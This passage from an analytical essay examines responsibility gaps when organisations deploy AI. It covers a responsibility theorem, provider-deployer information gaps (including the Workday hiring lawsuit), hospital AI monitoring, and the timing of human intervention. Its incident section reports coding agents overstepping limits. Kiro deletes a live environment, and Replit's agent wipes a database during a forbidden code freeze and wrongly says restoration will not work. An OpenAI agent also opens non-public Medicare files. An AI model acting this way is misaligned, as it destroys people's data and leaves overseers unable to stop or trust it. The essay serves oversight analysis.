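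The claim that nobody can foresee more than 1 − Λ is also doubtful. If an AI system refuses 95% of requests of a certain kind, the reviewer can predict a refusal with 95% confidence even if she has no idea how it reaches its answers. An intermediate step in the proof accounts for how common an outcome is, but the final bound omits this.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned below the threshold. Their argument assumes that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, but they have shown only an upper bound on these chances, and the assumption requires a lower bound.

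They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and all of them behaved as predicted. But they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula, so the test could show only that the program matched the mathematics. They acknowledge that the experiments establish internal consistency but do not test how well the model fits real systems. Testing that would require measuring Λ in a working company.

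The theorem doesn't apply when people review an AI system's output and the system receives no feedback during the same decision. The insurer's two approvals work this way, yet they leave a gap whenever the AI system wrongly refuses. A company can therefore satisfy all four axioms and still make decisions that no one could have prevented.

The result also depends on assigning every share of responsibility to an individual. Tibebu and Shemtaga say it no longer holds if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. Pooling the members' knowledge while keeping the other axioms would only raise the threshold. The insurer could avoid the theorem by holding its claims department responsible as a group (whether a company can be morally responsible is a separate question). But this alone wouldn't let the department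 reverse the AI system's refusals.

### Is a guarantee too much to ask?

Counterfactual responsibility can seem far too strict. Suppose a doctor takes the first step instead of the AI system and refuses a valid request out of spite. She isn't counterfactually responsible, because the reviewer might have refused it too, even if that reviewer approves 99% of the requests she receives. Most people would blame the doctor anyway. Mohsen and Naumov note that Frankfurt described cases in which the principle of alternative possibilities gives the wrong answer.

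On a rival view, people are responsible for an outcome if they bring it about, or "see to it". In the simplest version of this view, the responsible person is whoever removed the last chance of a different outcome. When participants act one at a time, every avoidable harm has exactly one such person, here the spiteful doctor.

Shi considers the simple form too broad. If a doctor leaves a patient in mortal danger untreated for six days and cures him on the seventh, she has removed the last chance of his death, but she hardly deserves credit for making sure that he lived. Shi therefore adds the condition that the person could have guaranteed the outcome at every point from the start. The spiteful doctor meets this condition, since she could always have made sure of a refusal, and so does a clemency board that turns a petition down.

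Even so, Shi shows that some outcomes have no one responsible in either sense. In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, three people vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. No single voter could have saved the cat or guaranteed its death. Under a third definition, best-effort responsibility, all three are responsible because none of them cast the vote most likely to save it. This definition suits a single simultaneous vote, but it is unclear what the best effort would be when people act in sequence.

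One can also ask who is responsible for the gap itself. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed because nobody was assigned to it. The committee chair is second-order responsible, since she could have assigned a reviewer, who would then have been responsible for not reviewing it. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, one can look for third-order responsibility, and so on. With *n* participants who act once each, someone is always responsible at some order up to the *n*th. At the insurer, the claims director would be responsible for the gap if she made the AI system's refusals final, because she could have sent every request to the reviewer, who would then have been responsible for any wrongful refusal.

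These ideas are better than counterfactual responsibility for deciding whom to blame, but a company can't use them to determine whether anyone could have stopped the decision. When the AI system wrongly refuses six more days, it has brought about the refusal, and the claims director may deserve blame for the rule, but the patient still goes home on day 14. To find out whether anyone could have helped her, the insurer has to ask who could have secured payment, though not necessarily with certainty. If the reviewer approves 99% of the valid requests she receives, a person at the first step who can send her a request has nearly as much power to help as someone who can approve it.

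The insurer can test an approval chain by running files with known answers through it and entering a wrong answer at one step at a time. For each wrong answer, it checks whether any single person or body, including whoever normally answers at that step, could have secured the right result within the intervention window, regardless of the answers at the other steps. It also checks whether that person or body had the facts and skill to know which result was right. If no one meets both conditions, and nobody outside the chain could have reopened the request in time, then no one could have stopped that mistake from taking effect.

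## Information held by another company or department

Suppose the insurer in the rehabilitation example fixes all its internal problems. The medical reviewer has time for each file, sees all the notes and can reverse any result. But in April the software provider changed its system to assume that a patient lives with family when the field for living arrangements is empty. As a result, its projections for people who live alone come out several days short. The provider's engineers discovered the fault in May and told no customers.

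In June the reviewer approves 14 days for a patient whose field is empty. She knows from the notes that the patient lives alone, but she assumes the software has allowed for this because 14 days is a normal figure after a hip operation. The engineers know it hasn't, but they have never heard of this patient and have no right to change what the insurer pays.

### What the provider and the deployer each know

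When a company buys an AI system, it and the vendor often each hold only some of the facts needed to judge a single output.

| What someone may need to know | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| How the system arrives at its output | Yes, at least in outline | Only what the provider explains |
| Known faults and recent changes | Yes | Only if the provider reports them |
| How the deployer has set up the system | Sometimes | Yes |
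| The facts of the case | Rarely | Yes |
| How the case turned out | Only if the deployer reports it | Often |

The deployer also has the authority, so the provider has to send it the facts in the provider's column. In the example, one email in May would have been enough to let the reviewer add days for every patient who lived alone and had an empty field.

Other faults are harder to deal with because neither side can see them in its own records. Suppose hiring software passes on 30% of applicants under 40 to the interview stage but only 25% of equally qualified applicants over 40. These figures are invented. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an employer would need this many applicants in each age group:

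$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.3\times0.7+0.25\times0.75\,]}{(0.3-0.25)^2}\approx 1{,}250$$

If the software holds back too many older applicants, an employer with 200 applicants in each age group would detect the problem only about one time in five. A provider that could pool the records of 100 such employers would almost certainly detect it, but those records belong to its customers. Even with the pooled records, the provider would know only the average effect, and would need the individual files to work out which applicants were wrongly held back.

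### The provider as the employer's agent

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen job applications, concerns this division between provider and deployer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

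Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination laws did not cover it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order by Judge Rita Lin, rejected that defence at this early stage. The laws forbid discrimination by employers and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. If employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whoever takes it on can be liable as their agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that this had happened, because on his account the software recommended some applicants and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. (The agent in this legal sense is the company Workday, and the theory would work the same way if its software were not an AI agent.)

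Judge Lin gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for that discrimination. Judge Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

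That is a gap in liability, and closing it does not enable anyone to stop a particular refusal. In the hypothetical, the employer can interview whomever it likes but doesn't know about the screening, while the vendor knows about it but has no say over whom the employer interviews. The vendor can rewrite or withdraw the tool, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to do so. Agency liability may therefore prevent many bad decisions while leaving any that still occur just as hard to catch.

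The order dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on disparate impact, the claim that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. It did not find that Workday had discriminated. In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed most of the claims under California law to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held Workday's liability under those claims would depend on its own conduct, not on whether its customers were liable.

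### Where the Workday case stands

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, which Judge Lin provisionally allowed to go ahead as a group claim in May 2025. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to approve much larger classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the existing group. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that she had not yet ruled on breaking up the group and that a hearing on the larger classes is due in March. The timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows that in July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal.

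In a court filing, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. The case concerns three features. One compares the skills on a résumé with those in a job advertisement, another rates how well an application fits the job, and the third searches an employer's records for earlier applicants. Workday says that most of its customers never used the skills comparison, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications at issue.

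The plaintiffs answer that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether the design disadvantages older or Black applicants. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes this as their main argument.

Both sides could be partly right. A fault in a shared design can reach every employer that uses it, and each employer's settings can make that fault harmless or worse. If so, nobody can tell what happened to a given applicant without knowing both the design and the settings, and the applicant usually knows neither. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that there have been few such lawsuits partly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

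### Test results on one side, applicant data on the other

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting this information even through the court. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and its customers' data on applicants. Maatman and colleagues report that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in May 2026.

Workday could withhold the test data because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were run to provide legal advice rather than for a business purpose. It had mentioned the tests in a published fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not oblige it to disclose them. Workday had no legal right to obtain the applicants' data from customers on demand, though some of the outside parties the plaintiffs had approached thought the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. The judge did order Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce,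 because it hires with the same tools.

Workday says publicly that it tests its products for bias, but an employer who wants to rely on that assurance would need to know which groups and jobs the tests covered and what they found. Maatman and colleagues, who work for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction so that they stay confidential. This is sensible advice for a company that expects lawsuits, but the protection depends on keeping the tests separate from ordinary business, which includes warning customers about faults. A provider that follows the advice may therefore find it harder to share results that would help a recruiter question a score.

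### Who watches a hospital's AI after it arrives

Information can fail to pass between departments as well as between companies. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts about what happens to medical AI after a hospital starts using it. Ten worked in clinical informatics, which deals with hospitals' data and computer systems. Five specialized in law or ethics, three were computer scientists and three were clinicians.

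Nearly all the participants knew that such tools can get worse over time. A new scanner, a new treatment guideline or a different mix of patients may be enough to cause this. Yet Owens and colleagues found no well-established monitoring programme, even at large academic hospitals. One senior informatics specialist recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that his hospital had later decided to check each tool at least once a year. Another participant had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed by chance that the data made no sense. The participant did not say that this system used AI, but a prediction tool that relied on its results would have gone wrong as well.

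When asked who should do the monitoring, participants often named someone else. A computer scientist thought that it was not a researcher's job and that hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to do it. The computer scientist suggested creating a new, well-paid position. Others doubted that doctors could do it, and one legal expert compared relying on the physician to sending every player off the pitch except the goalkeeper.

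A clinical informatics specialist described how a fault can stay hidden even when the staff are attentive. One nurse notices that a tool worked badly for a middle-aged Muslim woman. A few months later she sees it happen again, and another nurse had a similar case the year before. Each case looks like an exception, and nobody connects them. Unlike an employer that depends on its software provider, the hospital has all the information it needs, but that information is spread across several people's memories.

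Owens and colleagues use the term "responsibility vacuum" for maintenance work that no profession claims. Romanchuk and Bondar cite their study for the term but apply it to decisions that arrive faster than the person approving them can understand them. More reviewing time would help an overloaded approver, but it would not make a nurse in one ward aware of what happened in another.

The interviews don't show how common the problem is. The sample is small, all the participants do some academic research, and only two were based outside the United States. Participants may also have been reluctant to talk about failures at their own hospitals. Two other interview studies had similar findings, though. In *The Wild West of Medicine*, 22 healthcare practitioners from radiology departments and professional societies in the US and UK said that AI committees differed widely in membership and tasks,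 and that responsibilities for monitoring were still being negotiated. The participants in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally wanted vendors and hospitals to share the monitoring, and one did not want vendors to "mark their own homework". Supplying information costs money for deployers as well as providers, and two participants thought that vendors should compensate hospitals for feedback.

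Owens and colleagues suggest that some of this ignorance is convenient, because the law does not always hold institutions liable for harm they say they never knew about. Their interviews give more support to another motive, hospitals' fear of being left behind, which participants mentioned repeatedly. The point about liability comes mainly from earlier research on how organisations benefit from not knowing.

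The study covers who should monitor a tool but does not report who may switch it off. A data analyst might watch a tool's accuracy fall for weeks without the right to suspend it, while the chief physician who has that right never sees the figures. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that monitoring was more useful when it was tied to a way of correcting the tool, and that this required an owner and a route for escalating problems. One participant in the study by Owens and colleagues wanted to borrow the US rules for hospital laboratories, which require each laboratory to appoint a director who oversees its tests, including those already validated elsewhere. The nurses could send their observations to a director for AI tools, but to stop bad decisions, the director would also need the right to take a tool out of use the same day.

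### Contracts that move the liability but not the facts

A deployer's contract may make it responsible for faults it cannot see. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Two US senators have also announced a bill that would expose both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when an agent breaks into other systems. Dickinson Wright concludes that businesses are caught between the contract terms and the bill.

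A clause of this kind settles who pays between the two companies. It gives the customer no information about how the AI reaches its output, which faults the provider has found or what changed in the last update. It also generally can't take away the rights of people who never signed it, such as a patient or job applicant. They may still be able to sue the provider, which may then try to recover the money from its customer.

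It could even reduce the flow of information. Suppose a fault will cause losses of *L*, the provider bears a share *s* of them, and warning customers costs it *c* in staff time and lost sales. If money is all that matters, the provider will issue a warning only if

$$sL>c$$

In a hypothetical case where a warning costs the provider $50,000 and saves the customer $2 million in losses, the provider breaks even on the warning if it bears 2.5% of those losses. If it bears none of them, preventing them saves it nothing, though it may still issue a warning because it wants to keep its customers or because its engineers insist. The customer would gladly have paid $50,000 to avoid losing $2 million, but didn't know there was anything to ask about.

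Providers can fairly argue that they sell the same model to thousands of businesses, which choose the task, settings and permissions, and often have the only people who understand the cases. A provider that had to cover every loss would charge far more or refuse risky uses. This argument justifies making an insurer pay when it uses a projection of hospital stays to set its staff's holidays, but it is a much weaker reason for making the insurer pay for a fault that only the provider's engineers knew about.

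### Agents that work through outside services

An AI agent can divide the information among more companies. The insurer's agent might send the doctor's letter to one outside service to extract the facts, pass those facts to a second to project the length of the stay, and have a third write to the patient. Each service could come from a different provider, and the agent might replace one of them with a cheaper one next month.

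*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory of what such agents can and cannot move out of a company. It distinguishes the interface boundary, where someone starts a task and an agent routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where evidence, review, approval and responsibility sit. An agent makes the interface boundary easy to move, but the accountability boundary may stay where it was. Patients will still hold the insurer responsible for its decision, whichever service made the projection.

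In the theory, whether the accountability boundary can also move depends on how hard it is to verify that an output is correct and defensible, and on how far responsibility for it can pass to someone else, by contract or otherwise. If verification is easy and responsibility can pass, a company can safely buy the capability as a component. Otherwise, one organisation needs to keep control of the evidence, the review and the approval. Many tasks combine both kinds of work. The insurer could pay a supplier to extract dates from letters, which anyone can check against the originals, and still decide for itself how long a patient needs care.

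The theory is better read as advice than as a description of what companies do. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate it with examples from fields such as auditing and clinical decision support but don't test it on data. The hospitals in Owens and colleagues' interviews did not behave as the theory describes, because they had not built the means to gather the evidence even though their tools were expensive to check and their responsibility for patients was hard to pass on.

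Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when a company's decision rules move from its official systems into the instructions people give to agents. Suppose a case manager tells the agent to refer a request to the medical reviewer only if it exceeds the projection by more than five days. The rule now determines which patients' requests a doctor reviews, but it has no owner or version history, and nobody has tested it. If the case manager leaves, the insurer may not know that the rule exists. A company can therefore lose information about how it makes decisions even when no outside provider is involved.

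A failure in such a chain is hard to reconstruct. In the software companies that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, the reviewer cites the automated checks, and those checks rely on the agent's own report, so tracing an error back never leads to anyone who understood the change they approved.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, give the example of add-on skills for an AI agent that each pass a safety review but together break regulations. They want companies to record what each party contributed and what it knew. They measure a party's contribution as the probability of the harm minus what it would have been without that party's relevant decisions. Responsibility is proportional to this contribution, but is zero if the party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm.

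Suppose the patient with the empty field had a 30% chance of going home too early. That chance would have been 10% either without the provider's faulty update or if the insurer had filled in the field. The provider and the insurer therefore each added 20 percentage points. They share the responsibility equally if both could have foreseen the harm, and the provider alone bears it if only its engineers could. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions such as standards bodies, although the proportional rule does not determine how much that should be.

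Hu and colleagues judge foresight by what a reasonably informed company in the same role would have known, so neither side can escape responsibility by avoiding the facts. This is a good rule for dividing responsibility after the event, but it can't establish that anyone was able to intervene, because a reviewer who should have received a warning in May and still doesn't have it in June can't act on it.

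### Why providers keep details to themselves

Providers have reasons besides fear of lawsuits to say little. If a provider published its method, a competitor could copy it. Hydari and Muzaffar note that general-purpose models can already approximate much of what specialised AI products do, which makes the remaining advantages more valuable. If applicants learned how hiring software weighs each phrase in a résumé, some would write to suit it, and the scores would become less accurate for everyone. A provider may also owe its other customers confidentiality about errors found in their data. With some models, even the engineers cannot explain exactly why one patient got 14 days and another 16.

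These are good reasons not to publish the formula or the training data, but the medical reviewer only needs to know that projections tend to be too short for people who live alone when a certain field is empty. Disclosing that gives a competitor almost nothing to copy. A provider that can't explain an individual projection can still report the groups for which projections tend to be wrong. The real objection to sharing known faults is that it may reduce sales and help plaintiffs. A deployer can reasonably refuse to buy from a provider that won't take that commercial risk.

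A company can run a drill to test whether divided information leaves no one able to intervene. It picks a sample of wrong outputs whose cause it has since learned and lists the facts someone needed to recognise each error, whether about the case, the settings or a fault in the system. It then asks the provider and its own departments for those facts through the usual channels, without revealing the cause, and times the answers. If nobody with authority over a decision could have recognised the error without a particular fact, and that fact does not reach a competent person or body with that authority before the intervention window would have closed, then no one was able to stop the decision.

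## AI agents that act before anyone can step in

Suppose the insurer in the rehabilitation example now hears about every fault on the day its software provider finds it, and also buys an AI agent to do the case manager's paperwork. Once the medical reviewer has approved a number of days, the agent sets up the payments, ends them on the scheduled date and writes to the rehabilitation centre. A wrong date used to stay on a screen until somebody acted on it, which left time for a colleague to object, but the agent acts on it within seconds.

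### What an agent can do with someone else's login

To end a payment, the agent needs access to the payment system. The easiest way to give it access is to run it under the login of the employee who sets it up. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed 10 AI governance specialists and found that companies usually do this, so an agent can open or change everything its creator can. One specialist in healthcare explained that if a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, its users can access the records too. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and 10 interviews can't show how often this causes trouble.

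Having a login is different from having the authority to decide. The insurer lets its claims director change any payment because she answers for the rules and knows when to make an exception. If she sets up the agent under her own login, it can change any payment too, although nobody decided that it should. The case manager, who isn't allowed to change the number of days, could now ask the agent to do it. That might occasionally help a patient, but the insurer would no longer know who can change what.

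Many companies also require a second person to approve risky changes. They wrote this rule for employees, and a system that treats the agent as part of the employee who runs it may let the agent's changes through without that approval. Where the rule does apply, the agent's requests go into the approver's queue with everything else.

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, advise companies to describe "undo" in terms of consequences rather than commands, because restoring a file doesn't retract a release that has gone out. The insurer can restart a payment in a minute, but the patient may already have gone home.

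### Adding up the response time

To stop a wrong action, someone has to notice it, work out what is wrong, obtain the authority to intervene and then act. If *W* is the length of the intervention window, this is possible only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{authority}}+t_{\text{act}}<W$$

The clock starts when someone could first have noticed the error, so *t*<sub>detect</sub> includes the time during which a warning sits unread.

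In an invented example, a software update swaps the day and month in a date field. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, the insurer's agent treats 40 stays as finished, ends the payments and notifies the centres. The centres start sending patients home at 11:00, leaving 120 minutes to step in. The case manager hears about the notices after 50 minutes, when a centre calls him. The data team needs 40 minutes to trace the notices to the agent. Only the claims director may suspend the agent, and reaching her takes 45 minutes. Suspending it and asking the centres to keep everyone takes another 10 minutes.

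| Minutes needed to | Only the director may suspend the agent | The case manager may suspend it after a diagnosis | The case manager may suspend it immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Diagnose | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Obtain authority | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Act | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 145 | 100 | 60 |
| Share of such errors stopped too late | 61% | 25% | 11% |

The insurer currently fails the test by 25 minutes. It would pass if the case manager could suspend the agent himself, and pass easily if he could do so before anyone knew the cause.

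The last row shows why passing on average is not enough. The figures there assume that the case manager takes 50 minutes on average to notice such an error, and is equally likely to notice it in any given minute. Under the second arrangement, he will fail to notice it within the required 70 minutes a quarter of the time. The figures would be much worse at night or on a Sunday, when nobody answers the phone at the insurer.

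However, suspending an agent can itself cause damage. If an agent replaces a computer system by deleting the old one and then building a new one, a person who halts it between the two steps leaves customers with neither. The insurer therefore has to know which kinds of action are safe to interrupt.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million through a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The software did not use AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. On the eighth server, some orders triggered old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This code no longer registered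 when it had filled an order, so it kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight had a chance to step in before trading began at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent a group of employees 97 emails with an error message that named the old code, which left 89 minutes to find the missing update. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and the employees generally didn't review such messages. It would be harsh to accuse them of neglect, since Knight had never assigned anyone to monitor the emails.

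Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly after the market opened at 9:30 but took too long to diagnose it. Senior staff saw enormous positions building up in one account, but it held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, did not display the account's $2 million limit and could not stop orders. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff searched for the cause while the orders kept going out, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which set off the old code there as well.

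Knight lost about $10 million a minute, on average, over the 45 minutes. To decide to disconnect the servers, people needed to know only that Knight could not have wanted these trades, not what was wrong with the servers. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have averted the loss. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for violating a rule that already required automatic limits on orders. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

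### Deletions at Amazon and Replit

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on what followed, which drew on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro deleted the environment and rebuilt it, and service was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer who ran it and gave it the same permissions. AWS normally requires a second person's approval, but Kiro's change didn't need it.

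Amazon blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls and says that AI was not the cause. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

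The two accounts fit together fairly well. Misconfigured access explains why Kiro could delete the environment, and an engineer with the same access could have deleted it by hand. But if a colleague had been required to approve the deletion, they would have had a chance to stop it, whatever the permissions were. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The engineer could have stopped Kiro until the deletion began, and after that AWS could only rebuild. It is unclear whether the engineer saw the plan to delete. If the engineer did see it, letting it go ahead was probably a mistake rather than a responsibility gap. If the engineer had told Kiro to proceed without asking, nobody was in a position to stop that step. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in two outages engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests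 the second possibility. Amazon denies that the other event affected AWS.

A similar dispute followed in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) cites an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of incidents. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports Amazon's response that only one incident involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Requiring a senior engineer's approval restores the chance to reject a change, but senior engineers may have little time to spare. Nolan cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved.

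In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had already forbidden the change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the deletion on day 9 of his experiment.

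Lemkin had the authority to impose the freeze, but it was only an instruction to the agent, with no technical barrier to enforce it. Replit could have built one, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduces that the agent had been working in development, where programmers try things out, and that deleting live data from there "should never be possible". Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

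Lemkin also nearly lost his chance to undo the damage. When he questioned the agent, it replied that restoring an earlier version would not work. He recovered the data anyway, so he could still intervene when he had reason to think it was too late. Because he could undo the deletion, it didn't leave a responsibility gap in the strict sense. It would have left one if the agent had been his only possible source of information about its mistake. He later told Fortune that he would challenge such an answer next time.

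The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar experience with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Nolan recounts that a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase his live website, including a database with years of course data, when it should only have cleaned up duplicates. Users can make Claude Code ask before certain actions, but Grigorev had let it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. He noticed only once it had begun to destroy the site. AWS support helped him recover the data. For both men, how long they had to undo the damage depended on whether somebody had kept a copy.

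### Twelve weeks before anyone could close the portal

People usually notice a deletion eventually because something stops working, but they may not notice when an agent only reads their files. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

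OpenAI had authority over its agent but not over the portal, which belonged to the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in November 2026. In Australian time, the steps were as follows:

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the access in its records | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
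| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security team reads the email | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Executives agree to take the portal offline, and staff do so | 15 September | Less than a day |

Nobody could have prevented the access. Services Australia didn't know about it, and OpenAI's staff, who had the power to stop the agent, found out what it had done up to eight weeks later. The weakness remained, and someone else could have used it during the 88 days before the portal went offline. For the first 84 of those days, nobody with the right to close the portal knew there was a reason to.

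OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Knight's technicians had similarly looked for the cause before disconnecting the system. Thorough diagnosis is sensible when the person doing it can also stop the harm, but OpenAI was delaying an agency that could act and did not know it needed to. Kwon said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

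Services Australia was also slow, though by days rather than weeks. The email went to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The agency rated the incident low-impact, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it only on 19 September. The portal had been offline for four days by then, so this last delay may matter politically but did not keep the portal open any longer.

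An insurer and its software provider can write a duty to report faults into their contract. Services Australia had no such contract with OpenAI for this agent and had never chosen to use it. An agent that works on the open internet can therefore affect organisations that had no chance to arrange a warning.

OpenAI has since shortened the first step. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. OpenAI informed New South Wales of another incident within 48 hours, far better than 83 days, but the alarm did not keep the agent out.

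### Why a log is not an intervention

Companies that worry about their agents usually want a log of everything the agents do. Under the timing test, a log can shorten detection and diagnosis if somebody reads it in time, but it doesn't shorten the other two steps. Knight's 97 emails were a kind of log, and OpenAI had records of billions of runs, but neither record stopped the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare access by going through its records weeks after the event.

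Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They checked whether a reader could tell from each document how the agent's actions were recorded, where someone could stop them and what happened after a mistake.

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
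| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before an action with serious consequences | 6 | 40 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The documents describe records much more often than ways to stop or repair an action, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on how strictly one reads them. If partial descriptions count, 60 of the 63 documents cover records, 46 cover checkpoints and 40 cover repair. Partial descriptions typically mention human review or rollback without making clear when the review took place or which effects someone could reverse.

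Shi and DiFranzo do not claim that the undocumented controls don't exist. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and one person coded them. A paper on how well an agent repairs software is unlikely to describe a complaints procedure. The audit is therefore weak evidence about what companies do internally, but it does show that a company choosing an agent from public documents will often learn what the agent records but not at what point someone could stop it.

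They argue that more logging can make matters worse if it replaces other controls. The person who delegated the task has to check it afterwards, when it may be too late to change anything. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), who brought together 30 experts for a three-day workshop, add in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that an agent may act faster than a person could review and that another company may hold the logs. They consider audit trails necessary for oversight but insufficient unless someone in the organisation has the duty and the power to act on them.

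Logs are still worth keeping because they can help a company repair damage, work out who made a mistake and prevent the next one. Without its records, OpenAI would have had nothing to tell Services Australia. A log can also help people intervene when an entry triggers a stop or reaches someone who can order one in time to limit the damage.

### Does a person have to be able to step in?

One could object that the timing test sets the wrong requirement, since companies buy agents so that nobody has to watch each step, and no person can keep up with a program that acts in milliseconds. An automatic limit can act fast enough. If Knight had enforced the $2 million limit on that account, its software could have stopped trading long before anyone found the cause. Of the 370 executives surveyed in Elsayed and Jones's research, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a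 policy as critical or highly critical.

The objection holds when there is very little time to intervene. If an agent can delete a database in a few seconds, training and phone lists won't help, and the company has to block the deletion automatically or make it reversible. A person who sets such a limit uses her authority in advance, when she has time to think.

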